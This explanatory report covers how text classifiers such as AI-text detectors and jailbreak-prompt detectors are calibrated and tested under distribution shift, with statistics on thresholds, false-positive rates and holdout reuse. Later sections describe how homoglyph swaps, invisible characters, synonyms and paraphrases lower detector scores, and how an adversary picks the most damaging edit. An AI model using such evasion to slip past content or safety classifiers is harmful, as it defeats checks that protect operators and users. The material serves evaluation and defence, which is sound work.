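# Testing Whether Text Classifiers Generalise to Unseen Distribution Shifts

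## How a text classifier is trained, calibrated and tested

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. A detector is a classifier with two categories, a target class and everything else. It gives each text a score and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Schools and websites use detectors to find text from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and chatbot providers use them to find malicious prompts. Developers build and tune a detector on collections of texts. The texts it later has to sort can differ from those collections in topic, style or date, or because somebody has altered them. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. A detector generalises to a shift if it still flags the target texts and not the others. To test this in advance, researchers exclude some texts from building and tuning. What the test can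 show depends on which texts they exclude and at which stage.

### One text, from score to decision

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text that uses two closely related language models. A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The log-perplexity of the text is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and it is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Text from one LLM usually has low perplexity under another, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

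An odd request spoils that signal. GPT-4's answer to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist had a perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human and machine text alike. Binoculars corrects for this with a second quantity, the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same text are to the other model:

score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

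Binoculars flags text as machine-generated if it scores below 0.901. It correctly flags the capybara passage, which scores 0.73, but it also flags the US Constitution, which scores 0.76. Hans and colleagues attribute this mistake to memorisation, arguing that the Constitution appears so often in training data that its wording is as predictable to language models as their own output. Binoculars flagged three of the eleven famous texts they scored.

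Most detectors instead give high scores to the target class, and the rest of this discussion follows that convention. Binoculars scores fit it once their sign is reversed. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) subtracts the score from 1, which gives the capybara passage a score of 0.27, above the threshold of 0.099.

Binoculars uses two language models unchanged and doesn't learn from labelled examples, but many other detectors do. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a single output layer to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained all of the model's weights on texts labelled "human" or "machine". The resulting classifier gives each text a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that a machine wrote it.

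With either design, somebody still has to choose the threshold, and no score is a natural choice. *Who Writes What* (2025) reprints a comparison of detectors from *RAID* (2024), a large benchmark of human and machine text. At the seemingly obvious threshold of 0.5, GLTR, an early detector based on word statistics, wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts, and Binoculars flagged none. *RAID* therefore tunes each detector's threshold separately until the detector flags 5% of the human texts.

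### Error rates, ranking and a worked example

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of target texts that a detector flags at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Since a false positive can mean an accusation against a human writer, researchers usually fix the FPR and measure the TPR at that rate. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives a method for setting the threshold that needs only human texts. The method sorts the scores of m human texts from low to high, multiplies m by the target FPR and rounds down to get k, then flags any text whose score exceeds the (m−k)th. With 1,000 human texts and a target of 1%, k is 10 and the threshold is the 990th score, so at most ten of the 1,000 score above it. The FPR measured on new text,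 called the realised FPR, may differ from the target because of sampling error or a distribution shift.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can be computed without choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, and the area under it equals the probability that a random target text scores higher than a random non-target text. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

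An idealised detector shows how these numbers are related. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with mean 3 for target texts and mean 0 for other texts. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

- A threshold of 2.33 leaves 1% of other texts above it, so the FPR is 1%.
- That threshold lies 0.67 standard deviations below the mean of the target texts, so the TPR is Φ(0.67), or 75%.
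- The difference between a random target score and a random other score has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983.

With an FPR of 5%, the threshold falls to 1.64 and the TPR rises to 91%. With an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the TPR falls to 46%. The AUROC is 0.983 in every case.

The detector in the example is strong but realistic. Shen and colleagues trained and tested their RoBERTa detector on MAGE, which covers ten kinds of text and 27 generating models, and measured an AUROC of 0.982 and a TPR of 80% at 1% FPR. Weaker detectors separate human and machine scores far less. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, fitted normal curves to the scores of a simple log-likelihood detector on 200-token passages and found the two means only about one standard deviation apart. The fit predicted a TPR of 30.8% at 5% FPR, and they measured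 36.3%. The normal model did worse for Binoculars, whose scores on human text are skewed. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the fitted curve should have flagged 5% of human passages but flagged only 1.1% to 3.2%, so Janga and Zhan set their thresholds by counting real scores, much as in the recipe above.

A classifier can have a high AUROC but a TPR too low to be useful at a strict FPR. Hans and colleagues tried Binoculars with several pairs of language models, and one pair had an AUROC of 0.9968 but a TPR of only 0.32% at an FPR of 0.01%. One or two outlying human texts can determine the result at that FPR, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but an operator who wanted that FPR would have faced the same problem. This can happen because the AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including rates that nobody would accept in practice, as Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026)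 explain in *Beyond AUROC*. They study detectors of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a chatbot past its safety rules) and recommend reporting TPR at a stated low FPR, with AUROC as a supplement.

### Three uses of data and two meanings of "calibration"

Developers use three sets of texts to build and test a classifier. They fit the scoring function to the labelled training texts, set the threshold using the calibration texts, and use the test texts only to measure the finished classifier's performance.

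Cui and colleagues trained on 5,692 labelled documents from RAID and set the threshold on 3,000 human-written documents. They then measured the TPR on 600 machine-written documents and the FPR on another 7,521 human-written ones. No source article supplied documents to more than one of these sets. Documents from the same source resemble each other, so the test is too easy if one is in the training set and another is in the test set. Shen and colleagues took the same precaution with peer reviews, keeping all reviews of a paper together in either the training or the validation set. Even 3,000 calibration documents can be a small sample, because at the 0.1% FPR that Cui and colleagues wanted, only about three of them lie above the threshold.

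A detector that needs no training texts still needs a calibration set. For Binoculars, Hans and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a balanced mixture of human and machine texts. When they tested on three collections of ChatGPT output, they tuned the threshold only on news and medical texts, with machine versions from other models. The test could therefore show whether the threshold also works on collections it was not tuned on.

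"Calibration" also has an unrelated meaning, which this report calls probability calibration. A detector has this property if, for example, 90% of all texts with an output of 0.9 belong to the target class. Stretching or squeezing the outputs without changing their order destroys probability calibration but does not change the AUROC or the TPR at any fixed FPR. Shen and colleagues found poor probability calibration alongside a high AUROC when they scored 10,000 texts, half of them human, on topics absent from training. The output was at most 0.05 or at least 0.95 for 99.4% of the texts, but the detector was right on only 69% of these near-certain cases. It classified 60.4% of the human texts as machine-written with near certainty. The AUROC, averaged over the ten topics, was 0.934.

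### What a test can hold out

Researchers call a text "held out" if they excluded it from training, calibration or both. Papers do not always specify which, and the three designs test different things.

| Held out from | How the test runs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | Training included this kind of text, or there was no training; the threshold comes from other texts | Does a threshold chosen elsewhere still give the intended FPR? |
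| Training only | Training excluded this kind of text; the threshold comes from texts of this kind | Do the scores still separate the two classes? |
| Both | Training and calibration excluded this kind of text; the old threshold stays | What error rates follow if the user changes nothing? |

Binoculars has no training texts, so testing it isolates the effect of calibration. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) set its threshold for a false positive rate of at most 5% on one dataset, GEN, and then kept the threshold fixed. The rate was 3.75% on new texts from GEN but 30.2% on a different dataset, DetectRL-X.

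When Tang and colleagues choose the threshold using the DetectRL-X texts themselves, again for 5% FPR, the TPR is 9.2%, compared with 57.1% at the frozen threshold. The frozen threshold catches six times as much machine text only because it also flags nearly a third of the human-written texts, so the TPR alone is misleading. A test that keeps the old threshold is a fixed-threshold test; choosing a new one with data from the shifted distribution, while leaving the scores unchanged, is re-tuning. Reading "TPR at 5% FPR" off the test set's own curve is therefore re-tuning, even when it isn't reported as such, and doesn't show how well the old threshold would have held.

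Some contests test detectors on new texts of the same kinds as those in the training data. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such contest on RAID, in which the training data covered every subject area and generating model in the test. Several of the nine teams flagged over 99% of the machine text at 5% FPR, so one detector can evidently learn many sources at once. This design cannot show how well a detector would do on a source missing from the training data.

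### Kinds of shift

New texts can differ from the old ones in several ways, and the remedies differ too.

- Transformation: somebody changes a text in a way that should leave its correct label alone, such as a typo or a paraphrase. Cui and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged 75.5% of unedited machine text at a 0.1% target FPR, but under 5% after character-level edits that a reader cannot see.
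- Topic: Shen and colleagues trained on nine of the ten kinds of text in MAGE and tested on the tenth, with the same generating models throughout.
- Source dataset: they also trained on all of MAGE and tested on FAID, a collection of academic writing. The TPR at 1% FPR was 3.8%, against 80% on MAGE itself. Topic, generating models and the way of collecting texts all change at once here, so the drop has no single cause.
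- Generating model or attack type: FAID has a test part with academic text from three model families that its training part lacks. For malicious prompts, the counterpart is a new family of attacks; Tehabsim and colleagues work with twelve.
- Time: Shen and colleagues use human peer reviews only from before ChatGPT, because a review from 2023 or later may contain machine-assisted passages. An FPR measured on the old reviews need not hold for reviewers writing today, and newer reviews lack reliable labels to check it with.
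- Class proportions: test sets often hold equal numbers of human and machine texts, and real collections seldom do. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that about 35% of new websites by mid-2025 were machine-generated or machine-assisted.

A change in class proportions alone does not affect TPR, FPR or AUROC, but it can make a detector useless. Given 5,000 target texts and 5,000 others, the idealised detector with 75% TPR and 1% FPR correctly flags 3,750 texts and wrongly flags 50, so almost every flag is right. Given 100 target texts and 9,900 others, it correctly flags 75 and wrongly flags 99, so most flags are wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, which receive far more harmless prompts than attacks.

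The same distribution shift can raise one detector's false positive rate (FPR) and lower another's. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200-token passages, then applied them to 10-token passages. The FPR rose to 29.4% for Binoculars and fell to 1.0% for the log-likelihood detector.

### Three things called overfitting

People tend to say that a detector has overfitted when it does worse on new texts than in its published results. The term covers three different faults, and an ordinary test on held-out texts reveals only one of them.

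A detector overfits, in the textbook sense, when it fits peculiarities of its training documents and so has a much lower error rate on them than on new documents from the same sources. Any test set drawn from those sources and kept out of training will show the gap.

It is harder to catch a classifier that relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If every human text in a dataset kept the line breaks of its source web page, and every machine text was one block, a detector could score well by checking for line breaks. Test texts from the same dataset would follow the same pattern, so the score would stay high until somebody tried another dataset.

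Writing style may work this way in real detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers with the same manuscripts after professional editing. Each pair has the same author and content, so any change in score comes from the edit. The same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and score changes correlated with the amount of editing. The 13 detectors' FPRs on human text ranged from 0% to 100%. This comparison is good evidence that detectors react to polish as well as to origin. It does not show whether the detectors learned this from their training data, and the extreme FPRs could be due as much to badly placed thresholds as to style.

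Adaptive overfitting happens when researchers measure many variants of a detector on the same test set and publish the best result. Suppose twenty variants all have a true TPR of 75% and the test set has 600 target texts. If their errors are independent, the best variant will score about 78% on average, by luck alone. The published figure is then too high, even though no variant was trained on a test text. Cui and colleagues avoided one source of this error. Their detector mixes two scores, and they chose the weights within the training data because choosing them on evaluation data "would leak".

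Shen and colleagues were less strict with a similar choice. They combined their detector with a version adapted to each new topic, tried several weighting rules, and reported the one they call the empirical winner. This rule raised the average TPR at 1% FPR on the held-out topics from 58.8% to 69.0%. On HC3, a separate collection of human and ChatGPT answers, the same rule raised it from 89.6% to 92.1%. The gain may be smaller on HC3 partly because they picked the rule after seeing the earlier results. However, the detector already did so well on HC3 that a ten-point gain would have made it nearly perfect, so we cannot tell from the two gains how much of the difference comes from that choice.

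## What a held-out sample can guarantee in theory

Every measured error rate depends partly on which test texts happened to be sampled. Probability theory limits how large this effect can be if the test texts are independent draws from the distribution the classifier will later be used on and nobody has used them to build or choose the classifier. The limits weaken when researchers reuse the test texts and stop applying when the distribution changes.

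### One classifier and one fresh test set

Suppose a classifier gets a share p of all texts wrong, and a researcher tests it on n new texts. The measured error rate is the number of errors divided by n. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this rate exceeds p by ε or more.

1. Call the number of errors minus np the excess, and take any positive number s. The excess reaches nε exactly when exp(s × excess) reaches exp(snε).
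2. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. The probability in question is therefore at most the mean of exp(s × excess), divided by exp(snε).
3. Since the texts are independent, this mean is a product of n factors, one for each text. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to exp(s²/8), whatever p is.
4. The bound is now exp(ns²/8 − snε). It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2ε²n).

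The same argument covers a measured rate that is too low, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most twice as large:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 texts, the measured accuracy is within 4.3 points of the true value with 95% confidence. The bound holds for any classifier and any kind of text, which makes the margin wide. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.4 points.

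For a TPR or an FPR, n counts only the texts of the relevant class. If the documents are independent, Cui and colleagues' 600 machine-written test documents would give a margin of 5.5 points for the TPR, and their 7,521 human-written ones a margin of 1.6 points for the FPR. The FPR margin is too wide to be much use when the intended FPR is 0.1%.

Researchers usually compare several classifiers on one test set. Under the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply this bound to k classifiers chosen independently of the test set, which multiplies the right-hand side above by k. With 100 classifiers and 1,000 texts, the margin grows from 4.3 to 6.4 points. With a million classifiers, it would be only 9.4. The margin covers all the classifiers at once, so it still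 holds when the researcher picks the best one.

### When earlier test results shape later classifiers

The union bound requires a list of classifiers that doesn't depend on the test texts. A researcher who tests one classifier and uses its score to adjust the next has no such list, because different test texts might have led to a different second version. The bound therefore has to cover every version the researcher might have built in response to any possible series of scores. A test on 1,000 texts has 1,001 possible scores, so after 99 tests there are up to 1,001⁹⁹ possible versions of the hundredth classifier. The union bound over all of them gives a margin of 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

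Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the problem can be just as serious in practice. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected up to 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, dropped any whose correlation did not hold in the test set, and classified by a vote of the rest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set. By comparison, the Hoeffding margin for one classifier fixed in advance is 1.4 points on 10,000 examples.

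Using fresh test texts for every question would avoid this, but dividing 1,000 texts among 100 questions leaves ten for each, which gives a margin of 43 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues instead restrict what the researcher learns from each test (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015). They borrow from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a database while revealing very little about any one entry. If no answer depends much on any single test text, the researcher can't easily fit the peculiarities of the sample.

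Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the test set, which they call a reusable holdout. For each question, such as how accurate a certain classifier is, it takes these steps:

- It computes the answer on both the training set and the test set.
- If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomised tolerance, it returns the training answer, so the researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
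- If they differ by more, it returns the test answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- Once the budget is gone, it answers no more questions.

The number of test texts needed for a given accuracy then grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as long as few of them draw on the budget. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment on random data with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the test set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. They added less noise than their proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover that run.

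Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where a public leaderboard scores every submission on the same hidden labels. The Ladder reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. With a margin of 0.1, the best score can improve only about ten times, however many submissions arrive. Far fewer sequences of scores are therefore possible, so the union bound over the classifiers that could follow from them becomes useful again.

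For k submissions and n test texts, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt showed this by submitting random lists of labels, keeping those that scored better than chance, and submitting their majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the vote appeared to do well, although it was no better than guessing on the other 8,000. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance.

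This result concerns growth rates and guarantees little for a small test set. With 100 submissions, the constants in the theorem allow an error of more than 30 points at 95% confidence for 1,000 texts, and roughly 8 points for 100,000. The Ladder's guarantee also covers only the best score so far. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that if one participant holds several accounts, the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

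These bounds describe the worst case. Many researchers only check whether a new version clearly beats their best one, which Blum and Hardt point out amounts to running the Ladder by hand. This habit may partly explain why *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions.

### How far a strict threshold can miss

A threshold for a low FPR depends on a few texts even when the calibration set is large. For example, a developer aiming for an FPR of 1% might score 200 benign texts (texts outside the target class) and set the threshold at the second-highest score.

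To find the true FPR, replace each score with the share of all benign texts that would score higher. For randomly drawn texts, and if no two scores are equal, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true FPR is the second-smallest of the 200 shares, so it exceeds x exactly when at most one of them lies below x:

P(true FPR > x) = (1−x)²⁰⁰ + 200x(1−x)¹⁹⁹

The true FPR averages 2/201, or about 1%, across calibration sets. It exceeds 1% in 40% of them and 2.35% in 5%. The developer has only one calibration set and can't tell from it whether the true FPR is above 1%.

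The same reasoning works for any sample size and any rank. If the threshold is the r-th highest of n benign scores, the true FPR follows a Beta(r, n+1−r) distribution, with mean r/(n+1). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives the general form for the complementary rate, the share of benign texts that fall below the threshold.

| Benign texts | Threshold | Average true FPR | Level exceeded one time in twenty |
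|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | second-highest score | 1.0% | 2.35% |
| 1,000 | tenth-highest score | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | fifth-highest score | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | hundredth-highest score | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The recipe in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* uses the eleventh-highest of 1,000 scores, so the true FPR averages 1.1%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold at which the measured FPR meets the target. They drew 1,000 datasets with a target of 5%, and about half of the resulting thresholds had a true FPR above 5%. They propose instead choosing the lowest score that keeps the probability of exceeding the target below a small limit, such as 5%. For a 1% target and 1,000 benign texts, that is the fifth-highest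 score. This stricter threshold reduces detections. The idealised detector described earlier has a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 1%, but only 66% at an FPR of 0.5%.

A small calibration set may contain no score high enough to use as a threshold for the target FPR, α. If the threshold is the highest of n benign scores, the true FPR still exceeds α with probability (1−α)ⁿ. To keep this probability at or below 5%, Tong and colleagues need at least 59 benign texts when the target FPR is 5%. The same formula gives 299 texts for a 1% target and 2,995 for 0.1%. Cui and colleagues' 3,000 calibration documents would just suffice for 0.1%, but only with the threshold at the highest score. If three of the 3,000 score above the threshold, the true FPR has a one in twenty chance of exceeding 0.26%.

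*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies Tong and colleagues' method to text classification and illustrates the further advantage that a threshold chosen from benign texts alone doesn't change with the class proportions. By contrast, in the paper's example, a threshold chosen to minimise total errors has an FPR of 25.7% when target texts are twice as common as benign ones.

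A common rule of thumb for calibration set size can mislead when the target error rate is low. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keep a nominal 90% coverage rate between 88% and 92%. The error rate then has a standard deviation of about a tenth of its 10% target. With a 1% target, the same 1,000 points give a standard deviation of nearly a third of the target, according to the variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Matching the original relative precision would take about 11,000 benign texts for a 1% target and about 111,000 for a 0.1% target.

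All these numbers assume independent texts. Ramos and colleagues consider an extreme case in which each independent source supplies several almost identical scores. If 200 writers each contribute five texts that score almost the same, the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores belongs to the second-highest-scoring writer. The uncertainty is then the same as with 200 independent texts, and the true FPR exceeds 2.35% one time in twenty. Real texts by the same writer vary more, so the effective sample size would normally be between 200 and 1,000.

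### Why the guarantees stop at a new distribution

Hoeffding's inequality, the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Beta distribution all describe sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. A distribution shift adds an error that a larger sample from the old distribution doesn't reduce. Suppose the developer of the idealised detector knows the distribution of benign scores perfectly and sets the threshold at 2.33 for an FPR of exactly 1%. If benign texts from a new source score half a standard deviation higher on average, the FPR rises to 3.4%, and more texts from the old source wouldn't lower it. Ramos and colleagues show that, for independent test texts, a shift changes the whole range of possible error rates according to a function that links the old score distribution to the new one. Estimating this function requires data from the new distribution.

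Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask what someone can still infer about a new domain with unlabelled texts from it. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then serves a new user. For any classifier h from a given family, their bound holds with probability at least 1−δ:

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

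- error_old(h) is the classifier's true error rate in the old domain. An ordinary held-out test estimates it.
- d measures how different the two domains look to this family of classifiers. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on the old texts and how often it disagrees on the new ones. Estimating it takes no labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. The more mistakes it makes, the smaller the divergence.
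- The square-root term allows for estimating d from only m unlabelled texts per domain. It grows with v, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the family is.
- λ is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the old domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new domain is therefore at most its error in the old domain, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors in the two domains. Replacing the true d with an estimate adds the square-root term.

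Nobody can measure λ without labels from the new domain, since it includes the error of h* there. If a new user receives the same kinds of mail as the old users but wants exactly the messages they call spam, the texts look identical and d is 0. But whichever label a classifier gives a message is wrong for either the old users or the new one, so λ is 1. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people largely agree on what spam is. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from unlabelled mail.

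The bound is also too loose to certify a modern detector. Even for a simple family with v = 10 and 10,000 unlabelled texts from each domain, the square-root term alone is about 0.57. For a neural network with millions of weights, that term would typically be far above 1, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Even a small bound on total error would leave the FPR uncertain, because a 5% error rate on a balanced test set is compatible with an FPR of 10%. A large d also doesn't prove that a detector will fail, because the texts may differ in ways that don't affect it. The bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong.

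Transforming the held-out texts avoids part of the difficulty, because the altered texts keep their labels, so a tester can measure the classifier's error on them directly. This works only for transformations the tester has thought of.

### Counting transformations instead of texts

Suppose a tester applies five transformations to 1,000 texts each and the detector passes every time. For a claim about a sixth transformation, the sample size is five, the number of transformations tested. If the 5,000 individual results were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 1.9 points, but only for texts altered by those same five transformations in the same proportions.

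This structure arises whenever data come in groups. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) gives the example of predicting something about a child whose classroom supplied no data. The paper assumes random sampling of classrooms, then of children within each classroom. Sampling more children per classroom improves estimates for those classrooms, but learning how much classrooms vary requires sampling more classrooms.

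Exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the groups is equally probable, links old groups to a new one. If a new transformation is exchangeable with K tested ones, and no two do equal damage, each of the K+1 is equally likely to be the worst, so the new one is the worst yet with probability 1/(K+1). That probability is 17% after five tested transformations, 8% after eleven and 5% after nineteen.

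A pass mark allows a statement about the whole pool from which the transformations come. Suppose the tester draws them independently and a share q of the pool would make the detector fail. The detector then passes all K tests with probability (1−q)ᴷ. The largest q that still leaves this probability at 5% or more is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

A detector that passes all of five transformations could still fail on up to 45% of such transformations. If it passes all of eleven, it could still fail on up to 24%. To exclude a failure share above 5%, the tester needs 59 transformations without a single failure. This matches Tong and colleagues' minimum of 59 benign texts because both calculations use the probability that a run of draws misses something that makes up 5% of the pool.

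Testing each transformation on more texts helps show whether it passes. With ten texts, the measured TPR could be far off and a pass could be luck. With 1,000, the result is usually clear, and the tester would learn more from another transformation than from another thousand texts. The same reasoning applies to datasets, domains and attack types if the claim is about an untested one.

Related guarantees for the new group differ in strength. Some papers, including *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), control the error on a single new observation, averaged over groups. A method could reach a 95% average success rate by succeeding 95% of the time on every transformation, or by failing completely on one transformation in twenty and succeeding every time on the rest. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) also considers a stronger guarantee, in which the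 method succeeds on a stated share of a new group's observations with a stated probability. For a detector, an example would be "with 90% probability, it flags at least 80% of target texts under a new transformation". An operator who expects one transformation to dominate the incoming texts needs this stronger guarantee.

Exchangeability is hard to justify even without an adversary. Researchers choose transformations that they know about and can easily program, and they can't sample at random because there is no list of all possible transformations. Many of the chosen transformations are also similar, so five ways of inserting typos may behave almost like one. The figures of 45% and 24% are therefore better read as optimistic than as cautious for a typical test.

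An adversary breaks the assumption altogether, because they choose the transformation for its effect on the detector. Suppose an adversary draws N transformations at random from the same pool as the K tested ones and keeps the most damaging. The probability that it is worse than every tested transformation is N/(N+K). With 11 tested transformations and 100 attempts, that is 90%, compared with 8% for a single random transformation. An adversary who can query the detector can also use its responses to design transformations outside the pool, and then the number of transformations tested sets no limit on the damage.

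## Experiments that alter the same texts

A transformation should leave a text's correct label unchanged, so a researcher can score the same text before and after the transformation and attribute any difference to it. Topic, author and source stay constant within each pair, unlike in a comparison between two datasets.

### Score, transform, check, score again

The basic experiment takes four steps:

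1. Score a set of texts and note which ones the detector flags.
2. Apply one transformation to every text.
3. Check that the label still holds.
4. Score the altered texts with the same detector and compare each with its original.

Naming a transformation doesn't describe the second step precisely enough. *perturber* (2026), which presents a software library of 68 named transformations, points out that two studies can both report results for "typos" but make different edits. The misspelling test in *RAID*, for example, substitutes common misspellings of whole words, while other researchers replace single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Strength varies as well, so Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, report results at several levels of alteration. They measure the strength of edits by the fewest single-character changes that turn the original into the altered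 text, and that of paraphrases by how similar the two versions are in meaning.

How a text can be altered without changing its label depends on what the classifier detects. A malicious prompt has to keep its intent. A machine-written text is still machine-written after a second program paraphrases it, but a human-written text that a language model has paraphrased is arguably no longer human-written, so paraphrasing is a poor way to measure false positives. Researchers also check the altered texts in different ways. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to discard any paraphrase whose numerical representation was too far from the original's. They set the cut-off by trial, because a looser one let through rewrites that changed the meaning. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, a study of spam text messages, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) kept only alterations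 that survive delivery to a real phone.

The last step should cover both classes. *RAID* reports that inserting invisible characters into machine-written texts raised the share that Binoculars flagged from 79.6% to 99.1%. It also notes that this change seems to make detectors label either everything or nothing as machine-written. If so, Binoculars would also flag almost every human text with the same characters in it, and the 99.1% would not be evidence of better detection. Cui and colleagues' invisible edits, by contrast, lowered Binoculars' TPR.

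### RAID and its eleven transformations

*RAID* (2024) was the largest early experiment of this kind. It collected up to about 2,000 human-written documents from each of eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry. It gave each document's title to 11 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using up to four decoding strategies, which are ways of picking the next token from a model's predictions. It then applied 11 transformations to the texts, bringing the total to over six million, and ran 12 existing detectors on them. Only the transformations produce true pairs, in which both versions come from the same text. Changing the model or decoding strategy produces a new text under the same title, so those comparisons match the prompt but not the wording.

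No single transformation was the hardest for every detector. Swapping letters for look-alike characters lowered the TPR of one commercial detector, Originality, by 75.7 points, but lowered that of another, GPTZero, by only 0.3. Swapping words for synonyms lowered Binoculars' TPR by 36.1 points but raised Originality's by 11.5, so a researcher who tried only synonyms would have judged Originality robust. The researchers suggest that some transformations make a text more like a detector's training data, because the models that did the rewriting were similar in age and training to those whose output the detectors had learned from.

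The detectors' default thresholds produced very different false positive rates (FPRs). At 0.5, a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT answers wrongly flagged 15.8% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT 23.2% and LLMDet 96.0%, while the four commercial detectors stayed below 1.5%. For some detectors, no single threshold suited every domain. To reach a 5% FPR, RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing program, needed a threshold of 0.016 on recipes and 0.997 on film reviews, while Binoculars needed between 0.077 and 0.099 across all eight domains. *RAID* sets a separate threshold for each domain, which helps detectors like RADAR. A user who applies one threshold to every domain should expect worse results than the published ones.

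### Several ways to state a drop

Two detectors in *RAID* can switch rank depending on how the researcher summarises the results. The table compares Originality with GLTR at a 5% false positive rate. The middle rows cover one transformation, deleting articles such as "the".

| Measure | Originality | GLTR | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR on unaltered text | 85.0% | 62.6% | Originality |
| TPR without articles | 71.4% | 52.1% | Originality |
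| Drop in points | 13.6 | 10.5 | GLTR |
| Drop relative to the starting TPR | 16.0% | 16.8% | Originality, narrowly |
| Ratio of miss rates, after to before | 1.9 | 1.3 | GLTR |
| Mean TPR over 11 transformations | 70.3% | 53.5% | Originality |
| TPR under the worst transformation | 4.9% | 24.3% | GLTR |

The drop in TPR, in percentage points, is the number of additional misses per 100 target texts. The ratio of miss rates is more sensitive when a detector starts near 100% TPR, because a few additional misses can double the total. Both measures can favour a poor detector, because it has few detections to lose. Reports should therefore give the TPR after the change alongside any drop.

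The mean gives every transformation equal weight, however often it occurs in practice, and lets a good result offset a very poor one. Originality's average combines 96.7% on paraphrases with 4.9% on texts with invisible characters. The worst result should matter more to an operator who expects an adversary to look for weaknesses. But it can fall and never rise as researchers try more transformations, so it is only a fair way to compare detectors tested on the same transformations.

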